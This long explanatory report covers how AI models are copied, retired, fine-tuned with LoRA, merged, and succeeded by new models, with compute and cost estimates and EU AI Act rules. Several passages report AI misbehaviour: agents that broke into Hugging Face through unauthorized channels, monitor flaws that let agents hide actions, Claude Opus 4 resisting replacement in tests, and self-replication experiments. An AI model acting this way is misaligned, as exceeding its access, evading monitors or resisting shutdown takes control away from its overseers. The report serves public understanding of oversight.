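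That reassurance comes from OpenAI itself, and outside reviewers were less comfortable. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported on October 22 that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, so OpenAI might not have noticed a copy that needed to be stopped. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

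Both companies have since changed their rules again. OpenAI was releasing new models by November 17, as Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports, though employees at both companies describe debates about keeping some future models in-house. Anthropic announced on November 30 that it was pausing the general release of new advanced models. It will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model for AI research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Unusually, the waiting period restricts a developer's own copies, which can number in the tens of thousands without any public release.

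### Retired models and their weights

A developer that retires a model normally stops serving it, which ends its running copies, but the weights can stay in storage. Anthropic's customer documentation page *Model Deprecations* defines four stages. An active model has full support, and a legacy model gets no more updates. A deprecated model is closed to new customers, but existing ones can use it until a fixed date. A retired model is no longer available. In the version on its developer platform, *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model.

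Developers retire models because serving them is expensive, though storing them costs very little by comparison. Software can batch conversations only if they use the same weights. If 50 people are talking to one model and 50 to another, the operator needs a loaded copy of each, even when one copy could serve all 100 people. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves.

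In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of every model in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It wants to be able to run old models again for researchers and for users who are attached to them. It also has a safety reason. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement, and misbehaved when the scenario left it no other way to resist. Anthropic hopes that making retirement less final will reduce this behavior. Its most speculative reason is that models might have interests of their own. Anthropic also promises to interview models about their preferences when it deprecates them, but does not promise to act on those preferences.

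Claude Opus 3 went through this process and was retired on January 5, 2026, but it still runs. Paying subscribers can use it and developers can apply for access, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, so its status doesn't quite match the documentation's definition of "retired". Anthropic has not promised similar access to other models after they retire.

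In *On model weight preservation*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström objects that the commitment to preserve weights could be dangerous in an emergency. Suppose a company shuts down a model after finding that it has alarming abilities. If the weights survive, an outsider might steal them or an AI system might smuggle them out, so Häggström thinks the company should break its promise and consider destroying them. He seems right about the extreme case, because even after every running copy is switched off, anyone with access to the weights could decide to start the model again.

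### Copies that nobody authorized

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, in what at first looks like a case of AI reproducing out of control. METR counted about 1,200 agents in contact through an unauthorized channel and about 700 that took part in the attack, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

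But people at OpenAI had launched the training and evaluation runs that produced those agents. Reinforcement learning involves running many copies of a model on many tasks, so OpenAI had planned for a large population, but it had not authorized the agents' behaviour. In May and June it had begun training several research models that it did not intend to release, and in many of the training environments it had not enabled internet access or contact between agents. The agents found ways to communicate anyway, which an inspector who only counted copies would have missed.

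OpenAI could also still stop the copies. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service it used in training to run containers, which are sealed-off software environments where agents can run code. According to an August post by OpenAI, it also paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, then restored the work piece by piece. The shutdown came a week after the attack because OpenAI took that long to discover it.

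If an agent moved weights to a machine outside the developer's control, that copy would no longer depend on the original. Evaluations in 2025 and 2026 found that some models can set up a working copy on another machine, in test environments that the evaluators had deliberately left weak. On October 12, 2026, Anthropic warned that small models might be only months away from doing this on poorly secured household devices. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that in Anthropic's experiments, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could complete the separate steps but struggled to get through the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the sequence in simplified tests with some security steps removed.

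Anthropic forecasts that small models will be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and that small replicators that carry their own weights will follow soon after. If a program spreads from machine to machine but sends its requests to a hosted model, it has copied only itself, and the host can still stop it by closing the account it uses. A program that carries the weights doesn't need a host, so it can't be stopped this way.

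Sceptics reply that models are too large to move around efficiently and could not find enough computing power to operate independently. Some accuse Anthropic of "vendor exaggeration", according to The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic*. The objection about size is strong for the largest models. At four bits per weight, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 GB, and sending it over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second would take more than two days. A data centre's connection is far faster, but a transfer that big is conspicuous to anyone monitoring outgoing traffic. The objection is much weaker for small models. The example model's 15 GB file is no larger than a few films and would take 100 minutes to send over the same home connection.

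Hardware is the more serious obstacle. Few household devices have enough memory for those 15 GB. One that did, and could read them at 10 GB a second, would take at least 1.5 seconds to produce each token. If the example model needed as many tokens as GPT-5 did on METR's software tasks, it would take between 42 hours and 17 days to do an hour of human work. A model that uses only part of its weights for each token would be several times faster but still slow.

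Anthropic doesn't really dispute this. It expects such systems to replicate slowly and to rely on insecure, widely available devices, though it warns that they might also target data-centre processors. It worries mostly that they would be hard to shut down, because there would be no central point from which to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic could end thousands of copies at once because they controlled the weights and the machines the copies ran on. If a copy were running on a hijacked television box, the box's owner would have to stop it, and may not know it is there.

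## What does it take to make a variant, and who may make one?

Anyone who holds a model's weights can change them as well as run them. Both ways of changing them, fine-tuning and merging, are cheap because the original developer has already paid for nearly all the training.

### Fine-tuning every weight

Suppose the law firm from the earlier example uses full fine-tuning to teach the example model to draft contracts in its house style. The firm collects sample requests and writes the answer it wants for each. The training software then works through these answers as it did through the pre-training text. It adjusts all 30 billion weights, but usually in smaller steps, because large ones would damage what the model already knows. After one or more passes through the samples, the firm saves a new file the same size as the old one.

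If the firm trains on 100 million tokens (about 75 million words, counting repeats), the rule of thumb gives 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸, or 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40% utilization, the training would take one chip 45,000 seconds, or roughly 12 hours. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, the training costs less than $40.

Pre-training the example model took 360,000 times as much computation as making the variant, which took 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One copy of the variant, generating 50 tokens a second without a break, would use that much computation in 69 days.

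The actual cost is higher because people usually train several times with different settings and keep the best result, and somebody has to write or collect the examples. Reinforcement learning costs more per example because the model has to generate its attempts before the software can score them.

Memory is the other obstacle, because training software stores several extra numbers for each weight, including a running average of its recent adjustments. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, needed 1.2 TB of chip memory to fine-tune all of GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, although its weights take up only 350 GB. At the same ratio, the example model would need about 206 GB, though many training set-ups would need more. An H100 has 80 GB, so the firm would have to rent at least three chips for about four hours each instead of one for twelve.

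### Low-rank adaptation

Hu and colleagues at Microsoft proposed low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which avoids most of this. It leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a compact correction to them.

Most of a model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. Take one with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and call it W. It holds about 16.8 million weights. When the model processes a token, it describes the token with a list of 4,096 numbers, x, and multiplying x by W gives a new list of 4,096. Full fine-tuning learns a separate change for every weight in W. LoRA keeps W fixed and learns two thin matrices instead. A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. The layer's output becomes

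W x + B A x

A reduces the 4,096 numbers to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 4,096. The product BA is a full-sized grid of changes, but every row is a mixture of the same 16 rows of A, so the matrix has rank 16 and the method is called "low-rank". *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of new weights as the rank times the sum of inputs and outputs. Here that is 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072, or 128 times fewer than in W.

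At the start, B contains only zeros, so BA is zero and the variant behaves exactly like its parent. A starts with random numbers because if both matrices were zero, training would never change either one.

LoRA works well only if the change a new task requires is much simpler than the model itself. This held for the tasks that Hu and colleagues tried. On a set of language-understanding tests, the small model RoBERTa averaged 87.2 with LoRA and 86.4 with full fine-tuning, though LoRA trained 0.3 million weights instead of 125 million. For GPT-3, a rank of one or two was enough. These tasks were fairly narrow, such as turning a question into a database query, and Hu and colleagues expected harder ones to need more trainable weights.

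LoRA cut the memory needed to fine-tune GPT-3 from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. At the same ratio, the example model would need about 60 GB, which fits on one H100. LoRA saves much less computation, because training still has to run every token through W and trace errors back through it. It skips only calculating an adjustment for each fixed weight. In the GPT-3 test, training speed rose from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens per second per chip, which cuts the time by a quarter, so the law firm's 12 hours would become about nine.

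For GPT-3, the saved correction, called an adapter, took up just 35 MB at rank 4 with changes to only some of the matrices. A hundred adapters plus the original model need about 354 GB of storage, while a hundred fully fine-tuned models need 35 TB. An adapter works only with the weights it was made for, but it makes variants much cheaper to serve because the software can load the parent once and apply a different adapter to each conversation in a batch, with some loss of speed. Alternatively, the operator can add BA into W once and save an ordinary model file, which runs as fast as its parent.

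### Merging

Merging needs no training examples. The simplest method averages two models weight by weight:

new weight = λ × (weight in model 1) + (1 − λ) × (weight in model 2)

At λ = 0.5 both parents count equally. Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, review this method and several refinements. One of them works with changes instead of whole weights. Subtracting the base model's weights from a fine-tuned variant's gives a task vector, which is a list of everything the fine-tuning changed. Anyone can then add several task vectors to the base, scaling each one up or down:

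new weights = base + λ₁ × (variant 1 − base) + λ₂ × (variant 2 − base)

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.56 in a variant trained on contracts and 0.47 in one trained on Japanese. Averaging the two variants gives 0.515, and adding both changes to the base gives 0.53. Either way, the changes partly cancel, and enough conflicts like this can ruin both skills. TIES-Merging discards the smallest changes, picks the direction with the larger total change for each weight, and averages only the changes in that direction. Here it would keep the rise of 0.06 and ignore the fall. Another method, DARE, deletes a random share of the changes and enlarges the rest to compensate.

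Averaging two variants of the example model takes little arithmetic. It requires two multiplications and one addition for each weight, or 9 × 10¹⁰ FLOP in all, which is as much as the model uses to produce one and a half tokens.

The parents have to be compatible, though. Averaging makes sense only if the weight in a given position does much the same job in both models. Where a skill is stored depends partly on the random numbers from which pre-training starts, so two separately pre-trained models may store the same skill in quite different places, and their average is likely to be useless. Variants of one base still share its layout, which is why Akiba and colleagues confine weight merging to fine-tuned descendants of the same base model. People can also stack whole layers from different models, which doesn't require a common ancestor but often produces a model that writes nonsense.

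### Searching for a recipe

Nobody can tell by looking at the weights whether a merge has worked, and people used to find good recipes mostly by intuition. Akiba and colleagues, at the Tokyo company Sakana AI, instead searched for them with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the better candidates in each round and generates new ones similar to them.

The researchers wanted a model that could solve school maths problems in Japanese. They started with three parent models of 7 billion parameters each, one good at Japanese and two good at maths in English, all fine-tuned from the same base, Mistral 7B. Each recipe for merging them had six numbers, two per parent, which set how many of that parent's changes from the base to keep and how strongly to weight them. A program merged the parents according to each recipe, scored the result on 1,069 problems, and drew new recipes from around the best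 so far. After 1,000 trials, the researchers tested the top-scoring model on 250 new problems.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Japanese parent | 9.6% |
| Two maths parents | 18.4% and 30.0% |
| TIES-Merging without a search | 4.4% |
| DARE with TIES-Merging, without a search | 35.2% |
| Best result from fine-tuning one parent on the 1,069 problems | 43.2% |
| Merge found by the search | 52.0% |

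The merged model beat all its parents by a wide margin without training. But an answer counted as correct only if the reasoning was in Japanese, and the maths parents sometimes lost marks for answering in English. The researchers found that some of the gains of a related merge, made by stacking layers, were on problems the maths parent had already solved in the wrong language, so part of the improvement was in language rather than maths.

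Testing also uses up much of the compute that merging saves. A thousand trials on 1,069 problems produce more than a million answers. If each problem and answer came to 300 tokens, a search on this scale with the example model would take about 1.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, slightly more than the law firm's fine-tune. Merging's main advantage is that it doesn't require the original models' training data. The publishers of the two maths models had released the weights but not the training material, so nobody outside could have trained one model on all of it.

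MergeKit, a popular merging toolkit, added evolutionary merging after Sakana's paper came out, and a dedicated library called Mergenetic followed in 2025. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also describes Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to predict which recipe is worth trying next. This method finds merges of competitive quality with far fewer tests, particularly if the search only has to set the mixing proportions.

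Sakana's method is close to selective breeding, since the researchers chose the parents, the test and the number of rounds. Akiba and colleagues describe an experiment, Automerger, that left fewer choices to people. It picked two models at random from the top 20 of a public leaderboard and merged them with a randomly chosen method. Any offspring that scored well enough joined the leaderboard and could become a parent. Akiba and colleagues predicted that these models would become overfitted to the leaderboard's tests, and Automerger's creator agreed that the aim was more to learn about merging than to make better models.

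### The family trees on Hugging Face

The Japanese model in Sakana's experiment was a fine-tune of an earlier variant, which another developer had made by training Mistral 7B further on 100 billion tokens of Japanese text. Sakana's merge was therefore at least the fourth generation, counting Mistral 7B as the first.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped such pedigrees for all 1.86 million models then public on Hugging Face. They found 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tuned child, using the tags with which uploaders record what a model derives from. They left merges out of this part of the analysis, so each child has one parent. Only 40,922 of the children, about a fifth, have a recorded grandparent, and 10,965, about 6%, have a great-grandparent. Most people evidently fine-tune a well-known base model and nobody builds on the result.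 But with merges and other derivatives included, the deepest line reached nearly 40 generations.

IBM's language model Granite 3.1 has a family of ordinary size. It had 146 descendants over five generations when the researchers took their snapshot. Of these, 18 were made directly from Granite 3.1. Five were fine-tunes and 13 were quantizations, which are copies with the weights rounded to fewer bits. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, had descendants of their own.

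The census misses a good deal, including private variants, such as a law firm's, and links that uploaders failed to record. But counts of "derivatives" can overstate the number of variants, because they include quantizations, which are closer to imperfect copies. Merges were much rarer than the other kinds.

By spring 2026, the site had grown to more than 2 million public models (Hugging Face, 2026). Constellation Research quotes an August 2026 Hugging Face report that counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on the site and 82,506 of Google's models. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 for Qwen, as Fortune (2026) reports. The company may be counting differently or including other sites, but the lower figure is easier to check because it covers a single named site.

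Over the first seven months of 2026, users added roughly 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day. At 200 a day, that is 73,000 a year. Even if each took as much computation as the law firm's fine-tune, a year's worth would take only a fifth of the computation used to pre-train the example model once.

### Who gives permission

A developer doesn't need anyone's permission to fine-tune its own model. After the incidents described above, OpenAI made a new variant this way by training its long-running model to remember instructions better.

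With a closed model, an outsider can make a variant only through a fine-tuning service, if the developer offers one. The customer accepts the developer's terms and uploads examples. The developer trains the variant on its own chips and gives the customer access through an account, but never hands over the weights. The developer can screen the examples, test the finished variant, refuse to run it, or close the account later. It can also decide not to offer fine-tuning for its strongest models. Screening only catches what the developer thinks to look for, but a bad variant that gets through still runs on the developer's machines, so the developer can switch it off.

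Anyone who wants to make a variant of an open-weight model needs only the permission its licence gives, but licences differ a lot. The MIT licence, written for ordinary software, grants the right to "use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", which suits model merging well. The licence for Gemma, Google's family of open models, is stricter. Anyone who passes on a Gemma derivative must include a copy of the agreement, which bans certain uses, including sexual chatbots. Some Creative Commons licences allow changes but forbid commercial use.

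Many people seem to pay little attention to these terms, however. Laufer and colleagues found that in 15% of 320,065 parent–child pairs, about 48,000, the child had a different licence from its parent. Most of the changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Gemma's licence, for example, most often changed to MIT or Apache 2.0, both permissive. According to the conference abstract of their paper, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, such changes often violate the terms of the original licence.

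Laufer and colleagues infer that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. Carelessness could explain some of the move to looser licences just as well. About 30% of derivatives come with automatically generated documentation, so many uploaders may never have thought about the licence. Whatever the reason, the next person to download the variant sees only the new, looser terms, so a restriction the original developer wrote can disappear within one generation of variants.

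The European Union's AI Act gives developers a reason to give up this control. It exempts the developer of an open model from some duties, such as drawing up technical documentation, but only if the licence lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence that bans commercial use does not qualify, though one with narrow safety restrictions may. The exemption does not cover the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk".

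### The European one-third rule

The AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, such as writing documentation and a copyright policy. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), an outsider who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If every fine-tune made somebody a provider, tens of thousands of hobbyists would have these duties.

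The rule applies only to outsiders. The law firm Orrick explains in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) that further training by the original provider, or on its behalf, is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. With a fine-tuning service, it is less clear whether the customer or the developer has modified the model. The Commission wants to judge such cases individually and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor, which would seem to make the developer the modifier.

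A third of the example model's training compute is about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The law firm's fine-tune uses 120,000 times less. To reach that threshold, the firm would have to train on 12 trillion tokens, which would take one H100 about 170 years.

If an outsider doesn't know how much compute went into the original and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a fixed limit. For a model with systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, the level above which the Act presumes such risk. For other general-purpose models, including the example model, it is a third of 10²³. A firm that couldn't estimate the example model's training compute would therefore face a limit of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, about 65 times lower than the usual one. The fine-tune would still be about 1,900 times below it. Even the 100-billion-token Japanese run on Mistral 7B, which took about 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP by the rule of thumb,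 would have used only about an eighth of this limit.

A modifier that crosses the threshold becomes the new model's provider. It does not need a permit, but it must document the modification, adopt a copyright policy for the data it used, and publish a summary of that data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission, evaluate the new model, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

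The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may reach the threshold today, and says the rule is mainly meant for a future in which people use more compute to modify models. It also calls training compute an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. Sakana's merging recipe, for example, raised a model's score from 30% to 52% without any training, so a change of that size could easily fall outside a rule that counts training operations. The underlying test of "significant change" is broader and might cover it, but modifiers can't settle that by calculation.

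The one-third rule appears to have remained unchanged in 2026. The European Commission's summary web page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, still describes an exemption for people who make only minor changes, and notes that the guidelines are not legally binding. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone its rules for high-risk systems. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* lists guidelines on general-purpose AI dated 18 July 2026, but the year is probably a mistake, because the existing guidelines came out on 18 July 2025.

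Since 2 August 2026, however, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The law firm faces little risk from these powers because, by the Commission's criterion, it has not become a provider.

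## What does it take to train a successor?

A developer that trains a successor starts from random weights and has to pay for all of the pre-training, whereas someone who makes a fine-tuned variant starts from weights that another developer has already paid to train. Before pre-training, the successor's developer also has to find out which design and which data are worth the money.

### Small models first

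The developer has to decide how many parameters the model will have, how to arrange them, and what text to train on. No theory gives reliable answers, so researchers try the options on small models. They train two models that differ in one respect and compare them. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to pre-train the example model.

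Some techniques that help a small model do nothing for a large one, or make its training unstable. Researchers therefore repeat promising tests on models of several sizes, plot the prediction error against the computation used, and extend the curve to the size they want to build. AI companies spend most of their computing money on experiments, which Epoch AI attributes to this need to test whether methods scale.

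The developer also has to prepare the text. Raw web pages are full of menus, spam and duplicates, which the developer removes, often using a small model to score the quality of each page. The developer also sets the proportions of code, science, conversation and other kinds of text. An older model can write some of the text. If a model the size of the example model wrote 1 trillion tokens, that would take 6 × 10²² FLOP, a little under 1% of the pre-training computation. Writing all 36 trillion tokens would take a third as much computation as pre-training on them.

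### Pre-training on two thousand chips

At 40% utilization, an H100 does about 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour. Training the example model takes 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 4.5 million H100-hours. That would take more than 500 years on one chip, or 90 days on about 2,100 chips.

These chips have to work together on one set of weights. Suppose each adjustment of the weights uses a batch of 10 million tokens. The software divides the batch among groups of chips, and each group makes its predictions and calculates how every weight should change. The groups then average their results over the network and all apply the same change, so they start the next batch with identical weights. The run takes 3.6 million such steps, each lasting a little over two seconds. A slow chip or a faulty cable holds up all the others, which is one reason utilization falls far short of 100%. The software regularly saves a checkpoint,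 a full copy of the weights, so that the developer loses hours of work in a crash instead of weeks.

A developer with fewer chips can train for longer. Frontier training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, but Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are probably not worthwhile. Chips and training methods improve so quickly that a developer could start later and still have a better model by the same date.

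### Reinforcement learning and testing

A pre-trained model continues text, so it may answer a question with a list of similar questions. The developer fine-tunes it on sample conversations and then usually applies reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at each task, such as fixing a bug. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring attempts more likely.

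If the example model made 16 attempts at each of a million tasks, and each attempt ran to 10,000 tokens, it would generate 160 billion tokens. Generating them and then training on them would take about 3.8 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.6% of pre-training compute. The share of chip time would be larger, since generation uses chips less efficiently than training does.

Some developers now spend far more than this. OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 broke this pattern and took less compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI used a smaller model and did more of the training after pre-training. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that the old trend would have required 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training.

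Testing takes little computation by comparison. If the example model spent 100,000 tokens on each of 10,000 test tasks, that would come to 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about three times the law firm's fine-tune. Developers test for dangerous skills and bad behaviour as well as ability, and a poor result usually means more fine-tuning and not a new pre-training run. (Who decides that a model has passed is a question for the next section.)

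### How the example compares with real models

Epoch AI identified 33 published models that it thinks took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Here are some of its estimates, with a separate one for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the example model | Quality of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 3 | Low precision |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 6 | High precision |
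| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 23 | Speculative |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 71 | High precision |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 77 | Based largely on vague company statements |

Meta published the size of Llama 3.1 and of its training text, so anyone can estimate its training compute by multiplying the two. For closed models, Epoch AI often has to estimate training compute from the number of chips and the length of the run, or infer it from the model's test scores. When Epoch AI tried inferring it from test scores for models whose training compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

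No one seems to have published an estimate of this kind for any closed frontier model of 2026. A summary still on Epoch AI's site in September 2026 listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. In July, Epoch AI had put recent frontier training at around 10²⁶ FLOP, but such a round number is of little use for estimating any particular model's training compute.

The closest thing to a newer figure is a chip count. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said GPT-6 Astra was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia's chief executive identified them as Grace Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB200. A GB200 does about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so 100,000 of them at 40% utilization would do about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP a month. Two months at that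 rate would slightly exceed the estimate for Grok 4. But the total depends on how long OpenAI trained the model and at what precision, so this is only a guess at the scale.

### The final run and the rest of the bill

At $3 per H100-hour, the example model's pre-training costs $13.5 million. Grok 4 took an estimated 246 million H100-hours, which Epoch AI prices at about $2 each, for a total of $490 million. The run also used an estimated 310 GWh of electricity. The estimated hours don't quite fit the table's figure of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, because the chips would have had to run at 57% of their 16-bit peak, which is suspiciously high. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost only a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note quoted in Willison (2025) by Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, who got the figure from Anthropic. But the cost of frontier training is rising about 3.5-fold a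 year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

These prices cover only the run that produced the released model. They leave out earlier experiments, which developers often call "derisking runs", and models that were never released. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much is left out for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their spending on research compute when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each company's final runs from the compute used to train its models, and compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

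Final runs accounted for 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, while Z.ai spent $216 million and MiniMax $141 million over roughly the following year. If the example model's developer divided its money as OpenAI did, a $13.5 million final run would mean total research compute spending of about $140 million. With MiniMax's proportions, the total would be about $60 million.

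These are shares of spending. Chips tend to sit idle more during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably make up a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

A leading developer, then, pays mostly to find out what works. A rival can pick up some of this knowledge from papers and rumours, or by studying the finished model. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments and so spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits the prediction but Z.ai doesn't really, and three companies are too few to settle it.

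Spending has grown a good deal since. Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that in the first half of 2026 it spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and its own use of Claude, and less than half as much on serving customers. In the third quarter its total compute bill, including serving customers, reached nearly $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic runs all its computing as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it divides that pool, so the share that went to final training runs is unknown.

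### What earlier models contribute

Models now do part of the work of making the next model, so a developer's research budget can include its own use of a model such as Claude. Models write training software and programs that clean data. They write training text, such as worked solutions to maths problems, which a program can check before they go into the training set. In reinforcement learning, they grade answers on qualities that no simple program can check, such as clarity. They also do some of the research, launching experiments and interpreting the results.

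Anthropic has published the best-known measurements of how far this has gone, and says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, repeats the figure and adds that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per day as they did between 2021 and 2024. Neither number measures how hard the code was to write, or how much of it the company would otherwise have written by hand.

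In September, Anthropic added a measure of its AI research and development as a whole, saying that Claude "leads" 26% of it as of August, up from under 1% in February. The figure counts work at a level Anthropic calls AL4, in which Claude takes the lead and people supervise. Anthropic used its own models to assign the ratings, which is a weakness because an outsider can't easily tell whether the work changed that much in six months or the ratings were too high.

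The company also reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its own pace of development. Even with eight times as much code, one would expect this if coding was never most of the job. If coding once took 30% of the time needed to develop a model and now takes an eighth as long, development as a whole would be only 1.36 times as fast. For that speedup in coding alone to double the pace, coding would originally have had to take 57% of the time. Engineers who write code faster still have to wait for experiments to finish, and the number of experiments they can run depends on chips.

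Anthropic evidently expects the pace to pick up. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the document the company filed before selling shares, the blogger thezvi interprets its core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI. He adds that Anthropic itself says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

Even if a model did all this work, its successor would inherit none of its weights. The model would contribute only things that the developer could have got from people at much greater expense.

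### Distillation

The older model, called the teacher, contributes more directly in distillation, which has two main forms. In the simpler one, the new model, or student, trains on the teacher's answers as if they were ordinary text. In the other, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. If the teacher gives "cat" 70% and "dog" 20%, the student learns from one example that "dog" was also a reasonable choice, which "cat" alone would not show. The second form normally requires the teacher's weights or an unusually open service, since a rival with an ordinary account gets only the text.

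Distillation takes little compute mainly because the student is smaller or needs less text. Suppose the example model generates 1 trillion tokens, and a new network with 3 billion parameters trains on them from random weights. Generating the text takes 6 × 10²² FLOP and training takes 1.8 × 10²², which together is about an eightieth of the compute used to pre-train the example model. At the 15% utilization assumed earlier for generation and 40% for training, the total is about 124,000 H100-hours, or $370,000. If the student is as large as its teacher and trains on as much text, the saving disappears. Running the teacher over all 36 trillion tokens to get its probabilities would add a third to the compute of ordinary pre-training.

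Companies also use distillation to improve a model they have already pre-trained. According to Anthropic, MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Denain and Wu cite this as a possible reason the company spent less on experiments. The cost is not public, but it can't have been large. If each answer was 1,000 tokens long and MiniMax paid $15 per million tokens, the answers would have cost about $195,000, or about 0.14% of its research compute spending over the year that Denain and Wu examined. Training the example model on them once would take about 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP and cost another $5,000. If the answers were ten times as long, the total would still be only about $2 million.

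Only a company with a capable model of its own to improve can get that sort of bargain. If MiniMax fine-tuned its existing base model on Claude's answers, the result is a variant of that base model, because it contains none of Claude's weights.

A network that starts from random weights and is trained by distillation from a teacher model is a successor, however little it cost to train. Its training didn't start from an existing model's weights, and its developer could have made it without having the teacher's. How much of the teacher's character it inherits is a separate question, covered in the section on inheritance.

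### New generations built on old weights

A company can take an old base model, train it much further and sell the result as a new generation. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o1 and o3, for example, were probably made by further training a model at least as good as GPT-4o, though OpenAI released them as a new product line.

Grok 4 may be a more extreme case. At its launch, xAI showed a slide in which Grok 4 had the same amount of pre-training as Grok 3. On one reading of the slide, Grok 4's reinforcement learning used about as much computation as its pre-training. If xAI did that reinforcement learning on top of Grok 3's weights, which is plausible but unconfirmed, Grok 4 is a variant of Grok 3. However, Epoch AI's estimates of the total training computation for the two models are less than 10% apart, which doesn't fit that reading. The slide may have shown chip-hours, which yield fewer FLOP in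 reinforcement learning than in pre-training, or one of the estimates may be wrong.

Classifying models by training computation would give a different answer. If a developer trained the example model on a further 36 trillion tokens, that would take another 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the amount at which the European guidelines would treat an outsider's modification as a new model. This approach has some merit, because after so much training most of the weights may have moved far from their old values, and users would probably notice little resemblance to the original model.

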